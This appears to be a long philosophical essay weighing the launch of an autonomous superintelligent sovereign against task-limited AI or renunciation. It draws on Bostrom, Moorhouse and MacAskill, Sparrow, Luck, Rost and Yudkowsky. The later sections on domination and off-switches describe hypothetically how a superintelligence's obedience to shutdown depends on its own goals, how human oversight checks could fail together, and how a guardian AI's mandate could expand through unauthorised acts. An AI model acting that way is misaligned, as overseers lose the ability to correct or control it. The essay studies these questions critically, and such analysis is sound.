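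Bostrom reports that the best running time for the AI in Jones's model is very sensitive to how quickly extra income loses its value. He adds that people should tolerate far more risk if the AI also reduces mortality. A person who is already rich gains little from more income but may still gain a great deal from another decade of health. Medicine is therefore a much better reason than wealth to accept a high risk, so it matters even more whether task-limited AI can supply the medicine. The AI in Jones's model is also closer to a genie than to a sovereign, because people can switch it off when they have had enough from it.

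### What the models leave out

Readers of Bostrom's paper objected that it presents a false choice, and that medicine and limited AI could bring large benefits without a general, autonomous superintelligence. The objection is only partly fair, because Bostrom does model a fall in mortality before launch. But he treats it as a variation on the main case and doesn't estimate how likely it is, so his headline figures still compare a launch with something close to present medicine.

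In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant argued that the same reasoning supports cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, since it offers a chance of a very long life without endangering everyone else. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. But he thinks few people would choose cryonics, and he says longevity research has been slow so far. AI might speed up that research before anyone builds full superintelligence, which he takes as a reason to start any pause as late as possible. This is a reason to develop better medical tools before pausing, but it doesn't show that people must eventually build anything more powerful.

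Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection, that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They may also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait but concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry, and that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He agreed that people also want the world to continue, but said this belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

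The calculation can include that wish without counting anybody who doesn't yet exist. Suppose a person values humanity's survival after their own death as much as W extra years of their own life. If a launch fails, they lose the equivalent of those W years as well, so the cut-off becomes (1,400 − T) / (1,400 + W). If W is 40, Bostrom's 97 per cent falls only to 94. If W is 1,400, the cut-off halves, whatever medicine is available without a launch.

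Habryka said that people care strongly about humanity's future, and pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries. He also objected that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's existence on a slim chance of immortality. Another participant doubted that people care so much, citing falling birth rates, rising carbon emissions and a survey in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on the distant future. This is good evidence that people give future generations less weight than themselves, but it doesn't show that they would accept a large chance of human extinction in exchange for longer lives.

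Bostrom says that, all things considered, he would not endorse the person-affecting view. He treats it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks its implications are worth working out separately. Habryka found this hard to reconcile with the paper, which states flatly that surgery is the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a similar complaint. His *Full speed ahead!* accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Häggström writes that the prospect of the paper reaching policymakers, who might take it literally as a guide to policy, gives him nightmares.

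In the models, death is also the worst result of a failed launch. One commenter thought that a near miss might be worse, such as an AI that obeyed a few powerful people who then kept everyone else in inescapable servitude. Any chance of a fate worse than death lowers the cut-off. But Bostrom's paper mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive. If so, people could tolerate a chance of misalignment above the cut-off, because x measures only the chance of extinction.

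Bostrom describes a "full cup" stance, on which a life of about seventy years is already full and later years add little. He accepts that this would justify a much longer wait, especially for the sake of the young, who could lose most of a normal life in a failed launch. It would also make a task-limited world easier to accept, since bringing nearly everyone to seventy in good health requires far less than abolishing ageing. But he rejects the stance because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people still want to live after seventy, though not that they would want to live for another thousand years.

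Häggström's other main objection is that at least a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone takes such a risk. He notes that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss this. Kulveit also pointed out that a surgeon needs the patient's agreement, while in the model a planner seems to make the decision. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that patients can use a risk analysis to make up their own minds, and that one can study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide. He also expects the real decision process to fall short of ideal legitimacy.

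That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But a favourable result would not give anyone permission to launch, any more than good odds allow a surgeon to operate on someone who has refused. A vote would be unfair to the sick and the old, though. Bostrom argues that if policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, the launch should come earlier, because these people have less to lose and cannot wait. A referendum would give their votes no extra weight, and healthy people with decades ahead of them could outvote them.

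## What never launching costs over the very long run

People who don't exist yet would have no vote in a referendum on launching a superintelligence, though on the impersonal view almost everything at stake is theirs. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many of them lose the chance to live while humanity delays settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that advanced machinery around each star could perform 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore run about 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that people can be simulated, Bostrom also assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of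 more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom takes this as a reason to be careful rather than to hurry, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could use these stars for one billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1 per cent of the total, about the same as the expected loss from one extra percentage point of extinction risk at the outset. He concludes that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. By the same reasoning, a thousand-year delay loses one part in a million, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the launch risk by more than 0.0001 of a percentage point, provided the wait brings no comparable danger of its own.

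*Astronomical waste*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that writers often use Bostrom's phrase for failed or flawed expansion into space, although he coined it for the cost of delay. If people never left their own star, they would lose all but a ten-trillionth of the supercluster's potential. Someone who wanted to maximise the expected number of lives, and who thought that never launching a sovereign meant never leaving the solar system, should prefer a launch with a 99.9999 per cent chance of extinction to no launch.

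Bostrom's argument therefore supports very long deferral. It counts against renunciation only if renunciation would keep people from the stars.

### Stagnation and flawed realisation

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* sorts existential catastrophes into four classes according to whether humanity reaches technological maturity. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, define maturity as having economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". The classes are:

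- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good.

The frozen world is the most likely to stagnate, although other sciences could continue without better AI, and nobody knows what human researchers might achieve in a million years. In the Tool AI world, research would continue more slowly. If tools took 10,000 years to achieve what a sovereign could achieve in 100, the extra wait would take up about one part in 100,000 of a billion-year future. That delay matters a lot to people who are ill today, but it hardly matters over the long run unless tools eventually reach a limit. The set-task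 world has no obvious limit, because a superintelligent genie could do much the same research as a sovereign.

A ban that later generations can repeal is not permanent stagnation either. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft manuscript, warns that people may not notice when stagnation becomes permanent, just as a supertanker keeps moving long after its engine has failed. He suggests that a regime might keep one outlook in place worldwide with software that automatically censors dissent or lie detectors that discourage forbidden thoughts. A government could use the same kind of surveillance to enforce a ban on sovereigns. The danger of stagnation therefore comes more from how people might enforce a ban than from the lack of a sovereign.

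Flawed realisation is harder to rule out. A civilisation with perfect technology might fill its galaxies with machines that feel nothing, or spend its wealth on things of little value. People using genies could do this, and so could a sovereign with a poor goal.

### Whether settling space needs a sovereign

Bostrom's 2003 estimates don't depend on who directs the settlement of space. In their later paper, Bostrom and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up research until self-replicating spacecraft are possible. The spacecraft might reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars, with enough resources for about 10³⁵ biological lives or at least 10⁵⁸ digital ones. But Bostrom and colleagues credit this to superintelligence in general, not autonomous superintelligence in particular. An oracle could design the spacecraft and a genie could build them.

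Distance is the best reason to think that a sovereign might be necessary. A probe 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for an answer to a question, so it must be able to work alone. A task-limited system can do that without being a sovereign. Its order might be to build a habitat at one star, make two more probes with the same limits, and stop. People, or digital copies of them, could also travel with the machines and give orders on the spot. But an order to settle every reachable galaxy has no natural end, and a machine that spent a billion years carrying it out and revising its own plans would be close to a sovereign.

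The Tool AI world would have fewer options, because Aguirre would not allow a probe that was autonomous, general and superhuman. Autonomous machines that only mine and build might be enough if settlers dealt with surprises themselves. If settling this way took ten times as long, the loss from the delay would again be very small.

A sovereign might be more useful for dividing up space than for reaching it. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that the first wave of settlement will claim nearly all the resources that anyone will ever have. If ownership goes to whoever arrives first, a few people might take almost everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share, many may waste their shares or use them harmfully. A sovereign could impose a division and maintain it in places that human inspectors could not reach in time. But people could also give probes fixed limits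 on what they may claim, though they would need to agree on those limits before the first probes left.

The premise that only a sovereign could secure these resources therefore has little support. Without that premise, astronomical waste is a strong objection to the frozen world but a much weaker one to worlds with capable tools or genies.

### The narrow target

A society could settle every galaxy within reach and still make poor use of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this will probably happen unless people deliberately aim for something better. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They define value through gambles, so one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50-50 gamble between the first and extinction is better than a guarantee of the second.

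The test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives on Earth or beyond it. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others. They have replaced war with bargaining and restored the natural world, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. This description would also fit a task-limited world that had gone well.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a world that never launches an autonomous superintelligence could still lose most of its possible value without anyone in it noticing. Its inhabitants might own digital beings who ought to be free, or ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. If knowledge and friendship are what make a life good, they might fill the world with blissful minds that have neither. If bliss is all that matters, they might give up bliss for knowledge and friendship.

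The argument relies partly on a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five scores, a future that gets 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the fifth is worth 0.066. The average future is worth about 0.03, and even one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

These results depend on multiplying the scores. If value were their average, the future with one bad score would be worth 0.74. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare that future to a fortunate life spoiled by chronic pain or depression, which shows that one problem can do a lot of damage. But many people in chronic pain would deny that their lives have less than a tenth of the value they might have had, so multiplication may exaggerate the damage.

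The other part of the argument concerns scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a linear view, on which value grows in proportion to the resources people put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on this view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Getting close to the best also requires putting the resources to almost exactly the right uses, because these may be many times better than ordinary good ones. They cite a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what future minds might experience, but it is a reason to doubt that all good uses are about equally good.

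### Who would come closer

A narrow target can still be hit if somebody aims at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the series, observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. This provides a new argument for a sovereign. A sovereign with the right goal could pursue it for billions of years, whereas people might know what was best and not care, or care and be outvoted. They could even change their own preferences until they were content with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "tragically mediocre circumstances".

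Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) might not aim at this target, though, because it follows what people would agree on after reflection. Suppose the best future contains vastly more people than anyone now wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that few people find it intuitive that a larger population would make the world better. If reflection didn't change this, CEV might produce only a common-sense utopia. If it did, people with enough time and good AI advisers might reach the same conclusion without a sovereign.

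Programmers could instead give a sovereign one moral theory to maximise. The sovereign might come very close to the best feasible future if the theory were right, but a mistake in the theory might be impossible to correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill include this danger in their list, since the first generation with enough power might lock in values it hasn't thought through.

People have a better chance of correcting themselves, and a society without a single ruler can try several ways of living at once. Moorhouse and MacAskill think partial agreement combined with trade between groups is a more plausible route to a great future than everyone adopting the right values. For example, someone who wants an unspoiled Earth and someone who wants as many happy lives as possible could both get most of what they want if the first took Earth and the second took distant galaxies. The main weakness is that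 a group might extort the others by threatening to create something terrible. A sovereign could prevent this, and a legal system might too if it could reach everyone able to carry out such a threat.

Human deliberation seems more likely to find the right goal, while an autonomous superintelligence would be better at sticking to it once someone had found it. This favours postponing a launch over making a binding commitment never to launch.

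### What counts as a loss

On the total view, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, a small population with excellent lives achieves almost none of the possible value, so a world that stays on Earth is a disaster even if its inhabitants are content with it. A spacefaring world with task-limited AI might be nearly as good as one with an autonomous superintelligence, or better if its people used the resources of space better. Other impersonal views give less weight to population size. Critical-level views, for example, measure each person's wellbeing from a positive threshold instead of zero, so a vast population of barely happy people could make the world worse.

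On the person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing. A child born in a task-limited world in 2300 couldn't complain that an earlier launch would have given her a better life, because a launch would have changed who met whom and she would never have been conceived. The long-run loss therefore falls only on people alive now who might have lived long enough to enjoy the settlement of space. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of any of them doing so below 1 per cent, and the benefit might be so large that even a small chance matters. This possible benefit, like the medical benefits to people alive now, is also a reason to launch sooner.

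Views that put an upper limit on value are harder to apply, because much depends on what the limit covers. If it covers the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small to bring the total near the limit. More resources then add value at an almost constant rate, so the conclusion is nearly the same as on the total view. If it covers only humanity's contribution, a common-sense utopia could come close to the limit.

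Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Their illustrative values for a common-sense utopia are 0.0001 on an unlimited view and 0.8 on a limited one. If a successful launch were certain to bring the best feasible future, someone with the unlimited view should accept up to a 99.99 per cent risk of extinction rather than settle for the utopia, and someone with the limited view should accept up to 20 per cent. Both figures are too high if a successful launch might fall short of the best feasible future.

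A failed launch might be worse than extinction. On one limited view, there is no lower limit on how bad the future can be, and the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000. Someone who held this view should prefer a secure common-sense utopia to a launch with even a 1 in 50,000 chance of that future.

Another version adds up good and bad things separately, with a limit on each total. If a single common-sense utopia is worth half the maximum, a comparable amount of misery cancels half the maximum. One terrible star system could then cancel more than half the value of a civilisation that had settled every reachable star. People who hold this view have reason both to keep civilisation small and to want somebody to police it.

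Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think that putting an upper limit on value is enough to defend the comfortable world. The version most favourable to that world lets good and bad things cancel out before applying the limit, so one extra utopia could raise an evenly balanced universe from worthless to mostly great. They also think that people who are unsure which view is right should generally give the unlimited view more weight when choosing between good futures. But they accept that it is very uncertain how to compare such views. Someone who thinks it absurd to risk a wonderful world for a tiny chance of a better one could reasonably treat the absurdity as evidence against the unlimited view.

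Someone can also consider a task-limited world good enough without claiming that it is nearly the best. She can agree that a civilisation spanning many galaxies would be far better but deny that anyone must risk a good world to get it. A commenter in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against treating a future with a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best feasible one as barren, because it might still be far better than the present.

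Many of the things people want also need few resources on this scale. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5 per cent of the world's income could give everyone $40,000 a year once the economy had grown 50- to 75-fold. Bostrom writes in a 2024 draft that people would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, which is probably true of most people. This preference supports a good-enough standard for a society choosing its own future, though a total utilitarian would reply that the standard leaves out everyone who never gets to exist.

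In the same draft, Bostrom suggests that a "cosmic host" of advanced civilisations, simulators or gods may want humanity to build superintelligence, and may dislike delays that make us less likely ever to do so. Nobody has heard from such a host, and any claim about what it wants depends on guesses about the motives of minds unlike ours. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable. Even if the host exists, it might be satisfied with a well-behaved genie, so the idea adds almost nothing to the case for a sovereign.

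### If the machines have interests

So far, the comparison has treated AI systems as equipment. Bostrom and colleagues think some future systems may matter morally for their own sake, and that people could easily overlook this. A digital mind might run on a chip with no face or voice to show distress, and developers might create many such minds by accident during training. Sophisticated ones might have interests in survival, dignity, autonomy and political participation.

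Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility that it is wrong to own a being even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. Renunciation makes this problem much harder, because a superintelligent mind freed to pursue its own broad, long-term goals would be a sovereign. A permanent ban on sovereigns therefore commits people never to free any superintelligent mind in this way, whatever it turns out to want, though they could still free less capable systems.

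A world that relied on genies, systems that shut down after each task, might wrong them by shutting them down. If shutting down a digital mind kills it, and death is bad for that mind, such a world would cause death on an enormous scale. The harm might be smaller if operators kept each system's records, because, as Bostrom notes, they might later be able to restart it exactly as it was.

The best solution would be to build machines that have no such interests, and Bostrom and colleagues say it may well be possible to design an AI with human-level intelligence that has no interest in avoiding what we would call slavery. This is only a partial answer, because designing a mind to accept its servitude might be part of the wrong. A machine with no experiences would be safer, but Bostrom and colleagues also say it is quite unclear how sophisticated an artificial agent can become before it is sentient.

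A sovereign could protect digital minds everywhere, whereas competition between countries might weaken the laws that protect them. But launching a sovereign would not by itself free the other machines, and the sovereign would be pursuing a goal that people had chosen for it. Without a sovereign, people would have to agree on laws to protect digital minds and decide how far those minds should share in government. If citizens could copy themselves, the side that could afford the most copies might win every election. As one remedy, Bostrom and colleagues consider dividing a voter's share of political power among the original and the copies.

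The easiest way to avoid wronging artificial minds is not to create any. On the total view, that choice could lose an enormous amount of value, since Bostrom estimates that about 10¹⁵ times as many simulated people as biological ones could exist. A world can renounce sovereigns and still create digital people, because a digital person with ordinary human abilities is not a superintelligence. But a society that feared both powerful AI and mistreating artificial minds might ban digital people as well. On the person-affecting view, that ban would leave nobody worse off.

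## Whether rule by a benevolent superintelligence is wrong in itself

Some people would object to living under a superintelligent sovereign even if it treated every mind well, human or digital. Suppose it works exactly as its builders hoped. It prevents wars, cures diseases and makes no serious mistakes, and nobody has secretly changed its goals for their own benefit. Any objection that remains must be to the fact that it rules.

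### A kind master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers took control, people would survive "at their sufferance" and with luck might become pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to being a pet at all, however kind the owner. In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), he thinks people who worry about AI have mostly drawn the wrong lesson from Minsky's remark, because they try to ensure that the machines will be kind owners.

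His argument comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that defines freedom as the absence of domination. Its leading modern defender, Philip Pettit, says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices "on an arbitrary basis". Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interferer to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. Pettit's example is a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose. The horse goes where it likes, but only because the rider allows it. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's remark that freedom requires both open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door".

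Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, sets the argument out in premises, which come to this:

1. People should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them.
2. Anything able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them, even if it never interferes.
3. A friendly superintelligence would be able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
4. People should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

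Someone who thinks you are free as long as nobody actually stops you will reject the second premise. Sparrow replies that many women and employees have been at another person's mercy, and know what it is like to guess that person's wishes and avoid annoying them. He expects people to pander to a superintelligence in the same way, and to find it hard to make plans while they worry about its reaction. But people pander to a boss because his mood can change and flattery sometimes works. If a sovereign is as reliable as we have supposed, flattering it would be pointless, and people might rarely think about it.

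People ruled by a benevolent superintelligence would still need its permission to live as they chose. They would pass Pettit's "eyeball test" for free citizens if they could look one another in the eye without fear or deference, but nobody could meet a superintelligence as an equal. If people did not fear it, Sparrow's remaining objection would be this loss of standing.

Sparrow argues that the third premise holds even if a friendly machine would interfere only in people's interests, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. A government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat any attempt to overthrow it. His argument therefore covers any superintelligence that people can't control. If people could control a superintelligence that follows orders,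 the danger of domination would come from whoever gave the orders.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) conflicts with Pettit's test because it serves people's interests as they would judge them after long reflection, not as they judge them now. Yudkowsky thinks that humans dealing with one another should go by what a person says now. In his example, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He applies different precautions to a superintelligence, since the rule exists because humans are bad at predicting one another and too fond of meddling. He suggests that the CEV might stay silent when someone disagrees with it. He fears that if it argued with people, or even showed them its reasoning, they would stop inventing their own philosophies. That motive is respectful,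 but a government that never answered complaints would still fail Pettit's test.

Sparrow argues that people would be at the mercy of a machine that could harm them if it wanted to, even if its builders could guarantee that it never would want to. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits. He says people would be free only if the machine's design made it impossible for it to want to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could build such a machine or that it would count as an agent. Luck points out that a decent person can't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and is still an agent. That answers the doubt about agency, but people would have no more control over the machine than before.

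Luck mainly attacks the first premise. He points out that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would dominate people by all of Sparrow's tests, so anyone who would like such a God to exist must find a flaw in the argument. But the two cases differ in an important way, because nobody decides to create God. The people who launched a sovereign would be imposing it on everyone else, and would owe them a justification.

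Luck's better argument compares two futures. In both, people grow decadent and fearful, and decide to destroy any alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. In the first they go ahead, because their superintelligence can't act against human interests, while in the second it can, and it stops them. The second future is clearly better, although a machine dominates the people in it. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while something can still stop us from doing terrible wrongs. He adds that parents dominate their children, and that a child whose parents had no such power would be worse off, though he doesn't claim that adults are like children.

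This shows that freedom from domination can be outweighed. Even Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become pets. But Luck's example justifies only a power to prevent atrocities, and Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence should hold that power.

### Constitutions, consent and off-switches

The republican argument would go too far if it condemned every permanent rule. A republican has reason to dislike a constitution that nobody can lawfully amend, because people can't contest its terms by legal means. But such a constitution gives no living agent the power of a master. The people who wrote it are dead, and citizens can replace the judges and police who enforce it, argue for a new reading of the text or, in a crisis, ignore it. A sovereign would have a master's power, because it would interpret its own goal and enforce that interpretation,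 and nobody could replace it.

A sovereign that had very little discretion and applied a few fixed rules the same way every time would be more like a constitution, but people would have to live with any mistake in the rules. Yudkowsky says that if he dared to write down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three of them wrong.

**Consent.** A worldwide vote in favour would make a launch much less of an imposition. But the sovereign would still be a master, and people who voted against it or were born later would not have agreed to it. Informed consent is also difficult here. Yudkowsky thinks something about a good future is certain to horrify us, just as interracial marriage would have horrified most Americans in 1800. If he is right, people who saw the outcome in advance might refuse it for bad reasons, and people who hadn't seen it wouldn't know what they were accepting.

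The right to leave protects people from a bad club or a bad country because they can go somewhere else. But a sovereign that exists to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival must be able to reach people who leave, or they could build one. Exit could still give people enormous latitude. A colony around another star might live by its own laws for a million years, but only with the sovereign's permission.

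**An off-switch** is the most promising answer, since it would give people real control. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines a superintelligence with authority over a single domain, such as checking that states comply with treaties. Existing governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve the system, and must regularly reauthorise it. Rost assumes that the system tries to carry out its mandate, but it still fails the test of non-domination, because a formal right to override it gives people little control if they can't use that right in practice.

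Whether people could control a superintelligence with an off switch depends on why it would obey the switch. It might have been trained to value correction, or it might work out that accepting correction keeps people's trust. Either way, its obedience would depend on its own goals. People would be in control only if there were a barrier it couldn't get around, and Rost reports that nobody has demonstrated one for a system that capable.

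People would also have to know when to use the switch. Legislators may not follow a central bank's reasoning, but they can look at inflation, question the governor and appoint someone else, so if one check is weak the others still work. With a superintelligence, Rost argues, these checks would weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to judge how well it is doing. The superintelligence might even be the only one who understood whether the overseers were measuring the right things.

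Rost takes these tests from democratic and republican theory, and considers the objection that a superintelligence was certain to fail them. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, and that central banks largely pass the test of accountability although nobody elects them. That is a fair answer, but the paper may be too pessimistic about crude failures. People don't need to follow a machine's reasoning to notice that they are hungry or can no longer travel. A working switch would protect them from obvious tyranny, but not from a slow decline they couldn't recognise.

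Defenders of a sovereign could appeal to results instead of trying to satisfy Pettit. Rost borrows a theory from the philosopher Joseph Raz, which holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People would have to check the authority's record but wouldn't have to understand its reasoning. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy for AI. But a sovereign would change the world so much that people could hardly tell how they would have done without it, and better results wouldn't settle who has the right to rule.

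### Main characters

Yudkowsky, who proposed a sovereign, has a related worry. His essay *Amputation of Destiny* discusses the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's series of novels. The Culture is about 11,000 years old and has everything it needs. Its citizens live in perfect health for around 400 years, and superintelligent Minds run its ships and settlements. *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, a forum post, calls the Minds' control "absolute" and says the citizens live in a "sugar bowl" without realising it.

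Yudkowsky would object even if the Minds never meddled, because they take over "the role of main character". He finds the same fault in C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children are supposed to defeat the White Witch but Aslan, a magical lion, does it. The Culture's citizens justify their easy lives by helping less advanced civilisations, but a Mind could do that work better and faster. He writes that people "need a destiny to make for themselves", without Minds overshadowing them.

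An achievement may keep its value even if a greater mind could have managed it. People still play chess, though computers have beaten the best players for decades. Yudkowsky's essay contains a reply to this, since he complains that the Culture's elaborate games have no lasting consequences. But where the consequences are serious, leaving work to humans has a downside. Suppose a doctor spends ten years finding a cure that a sovereign could have found in an afternoon. If the sovereign held back so that she could have the achievement, it let patients die in those ten years who could have been saved.

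Superintelligent genies would raise the same problem, because people would know they could have asked one for the cure. People with genies could at least decide together which problems to solve themselves, whereas a sovereign would make that decision for them, perhaps after predicting what they would prefer. A sovereign could also undo what people had done. If a federation voted to break up and the sovereign then prevented the war that would have followed, the vote would matter less than the citizens thought. But most choices that shape a life, such as whom to marry or what to study, don't threaten anyone, and a sovereign would have little reason to reverse them.

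In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky wants people to grow into Minds themselves, at a pace that is good for them, and then decide what sort of galaxy to create. He isn't arguing for renunciation, but in the meantime he wants the first superintelligence to have no subjective experience if possible, partly so that it isn't a new person who outshines everyone else. He links this to CEV, which leaves moral questions for humanity to settle. A machine without subjective experience wouldn't compete with people for glory, but it could still overrule them, so his proposal deals with the loss of the leading role better than with the loss of power.

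One of his readers objected that somebody would become a Mind far sooner than the rest and take the leading role anyway. Another thought the Culture's people do need the Minds, because some humans will always seek glory by force and ruin things for everyone else.

### A guardian with few rules

Yudkowsky meant CEV to keep humanity "ultimately in charge of its own destiny", and he counts it as an advantage that people never hand that destiny to an external god, even a kind one. When someone objected that the help would still come from outside humanity, he replied that the programmers and their donors are human, so humanity would in a sense be solving its own problems. This reply is weak because a few people acting is not the same as everyone deciding. He also concedes that, until direct voting began, any particular choice the system made might be one that no human had intended.

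Defenders can reply better with his suggestion that a sovereign should set only a few background rules. He wants people to be able to learn all the rules in a reasonable time and predict how they will work. Such a sovereign might prevent only disaster and coercion. People would govern themselves within those limits, and could fail, quarrel and start again. This answers most of the argument from agency. It also partly addresses Rost's concern about reasoning that nobody can follow, since people could understand the rules without understanding the mind that enforced them.

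People ruled by a benevolent superintelligence would not be free by Pettit's definition, which requires that no one have the power to interfere in their lives at will. A superintelligence able to find and stop every secret attempt to build a rival could do almost anything else, and its restraint would not reduce that power.

The restraint might not last either. Rost describes several ways a limited mandate can grow. Suppose a guardian has authority only over engineered pandemics. It does so well that legislatures vote to put it in charge of hospitals too. During a famine it acts without permission, and hardly anyone complains. Because nobody can say exactly where pandemic prevention ends, it also begins to supervise farms and airports. Each step may be sensible, but together they leave people with little to govern. Rost thinks firm legal boundaries and independent reviewers might prevent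 this, although they wouldn't remove the domination.

Even a guardian with very few rules, such as one against coercion, would need a view of what people are owed. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old baby may have no wish to become an adult. A guardian that served only each individual's own volition might let babies develop into something very strange, while one that made sure they grew up would be overruling them for their own good.

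The best defence of a guardian is that people already dominate one another. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree and objects to domination by private parties, such as employers, as well as by the state. A guardian that reliably prevented violence and enslavement would free many people from domination by other humans, but it would also give everyone a single master, though one that rarely acted. Luck notes that Pettit wondered whether only god-like or "machine-like creatures" could sustain the republic he describes, though he may have meant this figuratively.

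Whether rule by a benevolent superintelligence is wrong depends on the alternative. If a few governments or companies would otherwise command superintelligences that obeyed their orders, most people would have masters anyway, and probably worse ones. In a world of working democracies where no group held that kind of power, a ruling superintelligence would take away much more freedom than it gave.

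### One set of values for people who disagree

Reasonable people disagree about religion, family, liberty and much else, but a sovereign superintelligence would act on one set of values for everyone. The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it is exercised under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) also relies on agreement, but among people's predicted wishes. Where those wishes diverge, Yudkowsky wants the machine to keep acceptable options open.

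Keeping options open is not always neutral. Suppose half of humanity believes that creating digital minds as servants is slavery, and the other half believes that a ban would be tyranny. If the sovereign does nothing, people who want servants will create them, and if it stops them until humanity agrees, it has imposed the ban in the meantime.

A majority might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky imagines that, even after reflection, 80 per cent of people are selfish and only 20 per cent care about fairness. The majority might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, since the majority would lose nothing by it. It might also take away the minority's say in later decisions. He calls this "a real possibility" but won't use a list of rights to prevent it, because the programmers would be imposing their own view of which rights are inalienable. His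 safeguard is the Last Judge, one person who can veto the outcome before launch, but the minority would have no protection after that.

In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed looking instead for fair principles that people could accept despite their different moral beliefs. In the dispute over digital servants, CEV would try to predict whether one side would eventually change its mind, whereas Gabriel's approach would look for a rule that both sides could accept while still disagreeing. This gives minorities more protection, because the rule has to be acceptable to them too. But people also disagree about what is fair, and somebody has to choose the procedure for settling that disagreement. CEV has the same weakness, as Yudkowsky accepts when he writes that the "decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

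In 2025 Joel Leibo and co-authors argued for many local norms, which would avoid having to merge everyone's values. A monastery and a stock exchange could then use AI systems that follow different rules. This suits disagreements that each community can keep to itself, but it helps less with questions that affect everyone, such as whether anybody may build a dangerous superintelligence. People who hate the norms they grew up with would also need a right to leave, and someone outside the community would have to enforce that right.

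A single sovereign could protect many ways of life, and its defenders can make a strong argument that it would do so better than competing powers would. Rivals tend to become alike, because a society that refuses useful machines may lose its land, or its young people, to one that adopts them. A small society could live without AI for thousands of years if a sovereign kept its neighbours out. It would survive among rival states with superintelligent genies only as long as they left it alone.

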